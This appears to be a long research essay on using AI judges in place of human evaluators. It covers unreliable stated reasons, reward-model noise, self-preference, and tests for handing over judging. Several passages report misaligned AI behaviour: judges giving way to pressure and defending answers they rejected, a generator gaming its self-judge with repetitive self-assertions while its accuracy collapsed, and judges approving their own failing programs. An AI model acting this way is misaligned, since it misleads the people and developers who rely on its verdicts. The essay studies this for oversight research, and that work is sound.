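A stated reason can predict what evaluators will choose next, identify what caused a particular choice, or show how to write better answers, but a reason that does one of these may not do the others. In the Solar Impulse example, "explains why the event matters" predicted 20 of 25 held-out choices. But writers who explain an event's importance may also write more clearly, so evaluators might have been responding to clarity.

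A stated reason can also be the real cause of a choice and still be bad advice for improving answers, as when an evaluator prefers an answer because it is padded. "More accurate" is good advice even if the evaluator actually chose the answer for its length. Developers who only want better answers can therefore tolerate a wrong explanation if they check the results, but anyone who wants to learn what people value needs to know the real cause.

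### Reasons for choices people never made

Psychologists have long known that people explain their own choices poorly. In a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. In a 2005 study of what psychologists call choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped the faces. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they hadn't made.

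In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick with the kind of comparison used to train AI. Fifty paid online participants each judged 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. For ten of the pairs, they also explained their choice on a page that normally showed only the answer they had chosen. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the one they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

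Participants failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Their written explanations fell into four groups:

| What the participant wrote about | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| Content of the answer they had chosen | 69 |
| Content of the answer they had rejected | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 |

The 42 explanations that described the rejected answer are the clearest evidence that stated reasons can be false. One participant chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate", which can't be why they had chosen the first answer.

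The 91% figure overstates the problem. More explanations matched the chosen answer than the rejected one, perhaps because participants wrote from memory without rereading the page. The reasons that matched the chosen answer may be genuine. Some participants also noticed a swap but didn't object. Nine who had reported none of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

The study was small, and AI models sorted the explanations, with a manual check. Its page also hid one of the two answers, while professional annotation tools often keep both visible. Evaluators who highlight passages as they judge, as in the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, are less likely to mix up the answers, but they could still be wrong about why a passage appealed to them.

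### AI judges that defend the wrong answer

Wu then ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges with 200 pairs of answers. Each judge chose an answer from each pair and gave its reasons. In the next message, the experimenter calmly referred to the rejected answer as the judge's choice and asked what made it stronger. Nine judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 such claims. In the remaining case, it first called an answer "unhelpful and repetitive", then described it as "focused, clear, and relevant".

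The judges could reread their first reply, so they could catch the error without knowing anything about how they had decided. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when Wu limited the first reply to the choice alone. Among all fifteen judges, acceptance rose significantly for four and fell for one, and six still caught nearly every false claim.

Open pressure had a much larger effect. The experimenter correctly stated which answer the judge had chosen, but said the other was much better and suggested reconsidering. The median judge gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen judges, because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. None of the fifteen is among the strongest models of late 2026, so current judges may give in less often.

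The experimenter gave an opinion without arguing for it, yet most judges then supported the answer they had just rejected. This is a problem for an AI that explains why an answer won, because it always knows which answer the evaluator preferred. A simple check is to tell a fresh copy of the model that the losing answer won. If it explains the false result just as convincingly, we can learn little about the evaluator from the original explanation.

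### Unreliable choices

People's choices may be unreliable too. Wu's participants agreed with the choices recorded in the dataset 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with their own annotators about 63% of the time.

A simple model shows how much noise this implies. Suppose two people share a preference, and each reports it with probability q and the opposite otherwise. Their reports match with probability q² + (1 − q)². If their reports match 63% of the time, q is about 76%, so roughly a quarter of each person's choices go against the shared preference. Wu puts the noise in the dataset at only 10% to 15%, but under this formula people would then agree about 75% to 82% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different tastes rather than mistakes.

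In ordinary annotation, the software records the choice before anyone explains it, and nobody swaps the answers, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for training data. To find out what wrong choices would do, Wu reversed a share of the dataset's 160,800 training comparisons and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

The average gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers measured the strength of the signal. Reversing 16.3% of the choices halved this gap for the smaller model, and reversing 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of choices reversed, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

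The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. If evaluators prefer answer A with probability P and someone reverses a random share s of all choices, A wins in the data with probability

P′ = s + (1 − 2s) · P

Suppose P is 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. If a fifth of the choices are reversed, P′ is 68% and the gap falls to 0.75. But A remains the favourite as long as s is below one half. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so the smaller gap doesn't affect it.

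A smaller reward gap still affects training. If the penalty for moving away from the starting generator is fixed, halving every reward gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the generator learns less from the choices. Reversing 30% of the choices also worsened the reward models' bias toward longer answers, raising the correlation between reward and length from 0.16 to 0.29.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original choices. Selecting with that same model raised the reward by 0.335 points, while selecting with a model trained on data in which half the choices were reversed gained essentially nothing. The second result was predictable, since reversing half the choices leaves no information about preferences. It's more worrying that the model trained on the half-reversed data gave its picks higher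 and higher scores as it chose from more answers.

Errors on close calls were the most harmful. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. The test reversed every one of those close calls. People are probably least consistent on close calls too, but they would get some right. The test also used much smaller reward models than commercial developers do, and Wu didn't train a generator on the corrupted rewards.

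### Explanations that change the judgement

If developers check an AI's reason by showing it to evaluators and asking whether they agree, the written argument can change the judgement it is supposed to explain. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested this on 100 common-sense questions, half of them about social situations. They had GPT-4o argue for and against the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments.

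| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, right | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social questions, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General questions, right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General questions, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against right answers had the largest effect, lowering those answers' ratings by more than a point. Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people take an argument for something obvious as a sign that it might be doubtful. When every answer came with a supporting argument, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.77 points to 1.03 on social questions, and from 1.94 to 1.05 on general ones.

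Ordinary people are experts on these questions, so evaluators may be even easier to sway on technical subjects. The arguments also swayed the 17 language models that rated the same answers. Supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings. An evaluator's agreement with a reason after reading it is therefore only weak evidence that the reason is correct.

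### What judges report about themselves

An AI judge may compose its reasons for a verdict after reaching it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open models pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other. Each summary had a label naming its source as either a language model or an older kind of program. The researchers first swapped the labels and then revealed the true ones. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the texts stayed the same. Some of these changes may have happened simply because the judges were asked again.

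The judges also rewrote their explanations when the labels changed but the verdict didn't. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's work over those labelled as an ordinary person's or an AI's, and that their explanations often didn't mention the label.

Tapwal and colleagues reduced the effect by making the judge quote evidence before it gave a verdict. The judge could not edit these notes later and had to base its scores on them. It then changed its verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases, but it called most of the pairs ties. Ties are reasonable for paraphrases, but this result doesn't show how well the method works when one answer is better.

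Self-explanations can still help with prediction. In one test from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 tried to predict another model's answers to related questions. It attempted 61% of the questions without that model's explanation and 76% with it. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 73% to 77%, so the explanations mainly helped it make more predictions.

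Predicting the effect of a change is harder, even for the model itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether an edit to a prompt would alter their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a mathematics problem and said that a short misleading addition wouldn't change their answer. With the addition, GPT-5.5 got the problem wrong in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Training improved such predictions, but a model didn't consistently predict its own answers better than other models predicted them. A model's account of itself may therefore rest on general knowledge of how language models behave.

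Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a judge's account of its decisions could help bring its scores closer to human ratings. The judge scored answers from 0 to 4 using a deliberately confusing rubric, saw the human scores and described how it had decided. Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote the rubric from this description. In a second version, Opus saw the judge's scores and the human scores but no description. The table shows the average squared error on new answers in one run, where the judge rated verbosity.

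| Judge | Opus sees the judge's description | Opus sees the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.813 | 0.427 |
| Trained to predict its own outputs | 0.613 | 2.800 |

The description helped the trained judge a great deal but made the untrained judge worse, and the untrained judge without a description did best. This was a single run, and the researchers call the effects across their experiments small and dependent on the setting. Even the trained judge's description included a mistaken claim, that a score of 4 meant "very concise", which Opus rejected after comparing it with the examples.

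AI judges can correct some errors if told what to look for. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), one model's accuracy on a test of bias towards long answers rose from 76.4% to 91.6% when it checked its own verdicts for that bias. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a method that compares the judge's reasons with a person's, as well as their verdicts. If both reject an answer but for different reasons, the method counts this as an error and revises the rubric. This can catch a judge that is right by luck, but it assumes that people's stated reasons are reliable. Removing people doesn't solve this problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people.

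### Testing a reason by editing the answer

A better way to test a reason is to edit only the feature of the answer mentioned in the reason, then ask evaluators to compare the two versions. The evaluators should be new, because people who saw the original may remember their choice. They also shouldn't see the reason, because it might sway them.

Here is such a test, with invented numbers, of the AI-generated claim that people prefer summaries that explain why an event matters. Developers take 200 news summaries that lack this explanation and make two edited versions of each. One version adds a sentence about why the event matters, and the other adds an equally long sentence with some other accurate fact from the article. Evaluators compare the two versions, shown in random order.

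| Comparison | Wins for the first version | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Importance added vs original | 124 of 200 | 62% |
| Other fact added vs original | 118 of 200 | 59% |
| Importance added vs other fact added | 104 of 200 | 52% |

Coin flips would rarely produce the 124 wins in the first row, but those wins don't confirm the stated reason, because adding any relevant fact worked almost as well. When the two were compared directly, the explanation of importance won 52% of the time, with a margin of error of about seven points. Evaluators seem to have wanted more information, and the stated reason probably didn't cause their choices, even though it predicted 20 of 25 of them. A small effect is still possible, because 200 comparisons have only about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%.

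Even if evaluators had clearly preferred the explanation to the other fact, developers would still need to find out whether it made the summaries better. A generator that has to explain why every event matters may start to exaggerate or invent the events' importance, and evaluators in a hurry may like the result. Experts with no time limit could check the added sentences against the articles.

This kind of test can also fail to detect a real reason when an answer has several advantages. A summary that is shorter and more accurate than the alternative may still win after someone makes it longer, because it is more accurate. Developers should therefore measure how much the win rate changes rather than whether the winner changes, and sometimes edit two features together. Other reasons, such as "clearer", are hard to test because no edit changes only clarity.

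The 600 comparisons in this example would cost about $400 at the $0.67 per human comparison that Lee and colleagues reported in 2023. Developers with hundreds of candidate reasons could use an AI judge to decide which to test, but the wording of the question matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied AI explanations of why a request had been refused. Three AI judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, whether or not changing the facts named in the explanation would have reversed the refusal. When asked directly whether those changes would reverse it, the best judge rated a valid explanation above an invalid one about 97% of the time, and the weakest did so 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers could tell which judge was more reliable only because they had checked what the changes did.

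## Whether an AI judge shares the generator's errors

An AI judge can make many mistakes and still train a good generator, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's. Random mistakes don't consistently favour one kind of answer, so they mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if the judge and the generator share a misconception, the judge favours the same wrong answers in every round, and training makes those answers more common.

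### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions. On 80 of them, it gives the right answer 90% of the time. On the other 20, it has a misconception and gives the right answer only 10% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 74%. In each selection round, a judge picks one of two answers to every question. If p is the chance of a right answer and a is the chance that the judge picks a right answer over a wrong one, the chance of a right answer in the next round is

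p + (2a − 1) · p · (1 − p)

Suppose two judges each pick the right answer in 80% of such pairs. One, the independent judge, has an 80% chance of being right on any question. The other, the matching judge, is always right on the 80 questions the generator usually answers correctly and always wrong on the other 20. The table shows the generator's accuracy after training with each judge.

| Round | Independent judge | Matching judge |
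|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 80.0% |

A developer who compared the judges after one round would find identical results. After two rounds, the matching judge approves nearly every answer, although a fifth of them are wrong.

Asking a judge several times doesn't help if its errors match the generator's. That judge's majority verdict over five readings is still right only 80% of the time, compared with 94% for the independent judge if its mistakes on each reading are unrelated.

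### How much models' errors overlap

Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. A standard measure of where they fall is

overlap = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong. If both models are 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of questions by chance, and their overlap is 0. If they fail on exactly the same questions, their overlap is 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting a shared mistake as agreement only if both models choose the same wrong answer.

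One study measured how similar the errors of 130 models were on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the cause remains unclear.

In a second experiment, nine AI judges decided without an answer key whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice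 version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on smaller models' labels. The larger models improved most on tasks where their errors had differed from the smaller models' errors. These results are correlations, and the models date from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, the strongest judges available now may be the most likely to miss a strong generator's mistakes.

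### Preference for a model's own text

AI judges also tend to favour their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. All three favoured their own text most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries' quality, but they could still detect bias by comparing the models' choices. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each prefer their own summaries to the other's, at least one of them is wrong.

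GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained to recognise their own summaries, their preference for those summaries grew in proportion to their ability to recognise them. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that models favour their own text partly because they recognise it.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested another explanation for self-preference. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so it may pick a wrong answer whichever model wrote it. The researchers measured how strongly judges favoured their own inferior answer over a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from a different model. With this control, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. None remained in a repeat of the news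 experiment in which GPT-5 decided which summaries were better.

This changes the explanation of the risk more than the risk itself. On the MMLU exam questions, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of beating a right one, and other models' wrong answers about 43%. Without the preference for its own text, the judge would therefore still often accept wrong answers to questions it can't answer itself. If the generator is a similar model, it most needs correcting on these same questions.

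Current models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

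| Judge | Average rank of its answers (all judges) | Places higher it ranked its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 |

The judges' average preference for their own answers was 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first almost every time, so its figure could hardly have been higher. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the average by 0.09 places, which suggests that they respond to style or content rather than to names. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

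Doctors had not yet finished checking the answers, so a judge that disagreed with the other seven may sometimes have been right. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing AI judges with people. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points more than human evaluators did, after an adjustment for how unrelated judges rated the same answers. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's answers by 5.3 points, so the preference can extend to an older model from the same developer.

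### Preference for AI writing

An AI judge biased towards AI writing in general would undermine schemes in which the generator learns from human answers better than its own, because the judge would overlook many of those answers. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five datasets into 4,729 judgements of writing quality, most of them by experts. Language models that judged the same pairs without special training scored below or only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. They did especially badly when comparing a human text with an AI one. In one case, a model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature.

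Training on experts' edits can improve an AI judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained smaller models on about 1,000 AI-written paragraphs paired with experts' edited versions, and the best reached 74%. The untrained judges included GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the latest models have the same weakness. Some newer evidence comes from a 2026 medical study, cited by Ansari and colleagues, in which AI judges favoured AI answers over human ones, mainly because of their length and wording.

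### Order and length

The order effects that Lee and colleagues found in PaLM 2 also appeared in the 2024 news experiment. Swapping the two summaries changed the verdict in 25% of pairs for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2. Order effects waste comparisons, but they are fairly harmless in training if developers randomise the order or have the judge compare each pair in both orders. The generator can't control where its answer appears, so these errors are like the independent judge's. Researchers still take these precautions with 2026 models, and Ansari's team found that correcting for position left the 1.22-place preference unchanged.

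Length is more dangerous because a generator can learn to write longer answers. In the medical experiment, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after adjusting for the model that wrote it. Longer answers may have been more complete, but people seem to value length less. Most of the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer more often than human evaluators did.

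### When reward rises and accuracy collapses

An experiment from January 2026 shows what can happen when a model trains on its own verdicts for a long time. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. After the model wrote a solution, the researchers asked the same model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was

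reward = log P(Yes)

where P(Yes) is the probability the model gave to answering "Yes". The model judged with its current parameters, so the judge changed along with the generator.

At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers rewarded correct answers using an answer key. With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to climb. The generator had learned to get the judge to accept solutions that were formulaic, repeated the final answer many times or declared that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

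As a remedy, the researchers put the correct answer in the judge's instructions for a random share of the problems. With known answers for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout. With 1%, or about 75 of GSM8K's training problems, it declined only slightly.

The reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability, which may explain why so few problems with known answers were enough. Suppose the judge gives a persuasive wrong solution a 99% chance of being correct and a plain right one 95%. The wrong solution then earns 0.04 more reward. If the judge can see the true answer, it might give the wrong solution only a 0.1% chance, and that solution then earns about 6.9 less than the right one. When this happens on 1% of problems, the average loss of 0.07 outweighs the usual gain of 0.04. The generator can't distinguish these problems from the rest, so persuasive wrong solutions earn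 less on average than plain right ones. If the reward were the probability itself, the persuasive wrong solutions would still earn more in this example. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation.

Giving the judge the correct answer may not work as well for tasks other than school mathematics. A judge that knows the one correct number is hard to fool, but a summary or a piece of advice has no single correct answer. People would have to supply careful verdicts instead, and a persuasive generator might influence those too.

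Separate reward models can also fail badly. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score meaningless text higher than good answers by GPT-5. One of these models ranked first on a public test, so good results on ordinary answers don't guarantee sensible scores on unusual ones.

### Ways to make judges err differently

Supporters of AI judging have several replies to these problems. Most tests of these replies measure whether a judge still favours its own answers, and few measure whether the judge and generator share fewer errors in training.

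The simplest response is to use a judge from another model family. This removes the judge's preference for its own text, but not the overlap in errors that Goel and colleagues found between different developers' models. In Rentschler and Roberts's mathematics experiment, accuracy still peaked and then began to fall with two of the fixed judges from other families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3.

Developers can also have the judge reason before it decides. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reported that this reduces harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models favoured their own answers more after reasoning. Reasoning may still make a judge more accurate overall, as it did for some of the trained judges described earlier, but a model that reasons while judging can still repeat the mistake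 it made when answering.

A panel of judges helps more. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combined the verdicts of five models from different families by majority vote. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Including good judges mattered somewhat more than including different families.

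A panel can't correct an error that all its members share. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time, but all five are wrong about the same 10% of questions. If their other errors are independent, the majority is right about 89% of the time, and adding more such judges can't raise this above 90%. On the questions that all the judges get wrong, selection favours wrong answers. In the mathematics experiment, a panel of four models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The generator learned to produce empty phrases that most of the judges accepted.

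The last reply is to use a rubric with specific criteria, such as whether an answer contains a comma or whether a program passes a particular test. Pombal and colleagues tried this with twelve judges on tasks where a program could check each verdict. For every judge, they calculated

ratio = wrong passes for its own answers / wrong passes for unrelated models' answers

with each figure measured as a share of the criteria that those answers failed. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Specific criteria also produced much less self-preference than asking the judge to choose between two answers.

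Another test with checkable results found no overall self-preference. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether models had used software tools correctly. GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 1.2 percentage points, while its ratings of four other models ranged from 2.4 points too low to 3.4 points too high. The result doesn't rule out a bias in particular parts of the task.

The results for programming were much worse. GPT-5 judged whether programs would pass certain tests without running them, and 97% of its verdicts were right. Yet it was about 20 times as likely to approve a failing program of its own as one by an unrelated model. GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot because it is a better programmer, but when the researchers compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy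 would have chosen GPT-5 as the best judge of its own programs, even though running the tests would have revealed all of these errors.

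## How to tell when humans can stop judging

Developers can't decide whether to hand judging over to AI from one accuracy figure. GPT-5, for example, gave the right verdict on 97% of programs but was a poor judge of its own programs. Developers also need to say which part of judging they want to hand over, because people may be able to give up some parts long before others.

### Labelling, auditing and setting the standard

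People label by choosing the better answer in a comparison, audit by checking a sample of the AI judge's verdicts, and set the standard by deciding what makes an answer better. For example, they might decide that a false statement in a summary matters more than copied wording.

Developers can stop buying human labels for a kind of task once the AI's verdicts are as useful as another person's would be, and researchers have designed tests for this. People should keep auditing the AI's verdicts until something else would reveal its mistakes, such as a program that runs the code it has approved. No accuracy test can show that people should stop setting the standard, because measuring accuracy requires a standard. An AI that predicted every human verdict would only reproduce people's standard. Whether it may replace that standard with its own is a question of legitimacy, like who should rate Community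 Notes on X.

### Why matching human agreement is not enough

Agreement rates are hard to interpret, though supporters of AI judging often point out that an AI agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. People often disagree because their tastes differ or they make careless mistakes, while an AI with the same agreement rate could be consistently wrong about one type of answer, like the matching judge in the previous section. A judge with high agreement can even be useless. If 90% of a generator's answers are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything matches 90% of careful verdicts but never finds a bad answer.

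Measuring agreement also rewards an AI for sharing the evaluators' mistakes. An AI that copies their errors, like the human simulator in the diamond example, agrees with them more often than one that is always right.

A judge weaker than the generators it marks can even reverse their ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this for yes-or-no questions in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and marks other answers by comparing them with its own. One generator is right on every question the judge gets right and on half of the rest, so its true score is 90%. Another is right on everything. Because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, the first generator matches the judge whenever both are wrong. It therefore matches the judge on 90% of questions, while the second matches on only 80%. In a selection loop, a generator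 that had overtaken its judge would seem to be getting worse.

A judge's test results can also go out of date as training changes the answers being judged. In the earlier example of plain, good and persuasive answers, suppose an AI judge agrees with experts on 10% of comparisons between a persuasive wrong answer and another type, and on 95% of all others. Before training, 1% of answers are persuasive, and overall agreement is 93%. After five rounds, 53.5% are persuasive, half of all comparisons are between a persuasive answer and another type, and overall agreement is 53%, although the judge hasn't changed. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about how long a trained judge stays useful.

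### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether the AI represents a group of evaluators at least as well as a member of that group does. This is more precise than asking whether agreement is high enough. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla judge the same 100 pairs of summaries, and so does the AI. The test then has five steps:

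1. Leave Ann out and treat Ben's and Carla's verdicts as the reference.
2. For each pair, work out what share of the reference verdicts match the AI's and what share match Ann's. The AI gets a point if its share is at least as high as hers, and she gets a point if hers is at least as high as the AI's. In a tie, both get one.
3. Average the points, subtract an allowance ε from Ann's average, and test whether the AI's average is significantly higher than what remains.
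4. Repeat the comparison for Ben and Carla, with a stricter threshold for significance because there are now three tests.
5. Pass the AI if it beats at least half of the people.

The statistic in step 3 is

t = (Ann's average − AI's average − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences in points. Say the AI is closer to Ben and Carla on 15 pairs, Ann is closer on 12, and they tie on 73. The averages are 0.88 for the AI and 0.85 for Ann. With ε = 0.1, t is about −2.5, and the chance of such a result if the AI were not good enough is about 0.7%. That is below even the strictest of the corrected thresholds, 0.9%, so the AI beats Ann. It passes if it also beats Ben or Carla.

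The allowance rises with the cost of human work, so Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled evaluators and 0.2 for experts. If Ann had been closer on 15 pairs and the AI on 12, the AI would not have beaten her with an allowance of 0.1 but would have easily with 0.2. An AI that is slightly worse than an expert can therefore pass. This may be a reasonable trade-off for someone labelling a dataset once, but a selection loop repeats the AI's consistent errors in every round.

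Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier. At least one model passed on each dataset except MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. Of the ten tasks, this is the most like judging in a selection loop. GPT-4o failed it even though it matched the experts' majority verdict on 68% of comparisons, close to the 66% rate at which two experts agreed. Results also varied within a task. All the models tested on images of skin lesions passed on colour but had difficulty with shape, so developers may need a separate test for each aspect of quality.

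Researchers already use the test to justify AI judges. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 items for each of two tasks, and a Gemini model passed the test on both.

The test has the weakness described above, since it treats the group's verdicts as correct. Calderon and colleagues prove that for categorical verdicts, such as yes or no, the judge with the best possible score predicts the majority vote, so an AI loses points when it correctly disagrees with the majority.

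### When different people judge different answers

Ann, Ben and Carla have to judge the same items, but in large projects each evaluator usually sees only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. The test draws three human verdicts for each item, replaces one at random with the AI's, and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. Agreement is scored from 0 at chance level to 1 when everyone agrees. By default, the AI may increase disagreement by at most a tenth, so if people score 0.60, the mixed group has to stay above 0.56. The AI passes if at least 95% of the resamples meet this condition.

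Across 18 models and 20 datasets, AI judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. On one dataset with known right answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Human agreement was below 0.2 on most of the datasets in which people compared AI outputs. At that level, passing the test is weak evidence that an AI can replace human judges. In simulations, even a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend improving the human labels first. The test often can't justify handing over the comparisons that selection loops use, because people's choices have too little in common for the AI to match.

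### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human ones

Developers don't have to choose between all-human and all-AI judging. Suppose they want to know what share of a generator's answers careful evaluators would approve. The AI approves 70% of 10,000 answers. On 400 others, people approve 63% and the AI 72%. The AI seems to be nine points too generous, so a corrected estimate is 61%. The general formula is

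estimate = H + λ · (A_many − A_few)

where H is the share that people approve, A_few is the AI's share for the same answers, A_many is its share for the rest, and λ sets how much weight the AI gets. With λ = 1, this gives 63 + (70 − 72) = 61. With λ = 0, it ignores the AI.

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between human and AI verdicts. With n human verdicts, N additional AI verdicts and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is the variance from the human verdicts alone multiplied by

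1 − ρ² · N / (N + n)

As N grows, this approaches 1 − ρ², so the largest possible saving in human labels is ρ².

If people and the AI each approve half of the answers and agree on a share a of them, they both approve the same a/2 of the answers. The covariance is a/2 − 1/4 and each variance is 1/4, so the correlation is ρ = 2a − 1. At 80% agreement, the correlation is 0.6 and the saving in human labels approaches 36%. At 90% agreement, the saving approaches 64%. The table shows how many human labels, combined with AI labels, give the same precision as 1,000 human labels alone.

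| Agreement | With 1,000 AI labels | With 10,000 AI labels | With unlimited AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 662 | 640 |
| 90% | 600 | 384 | 360 |

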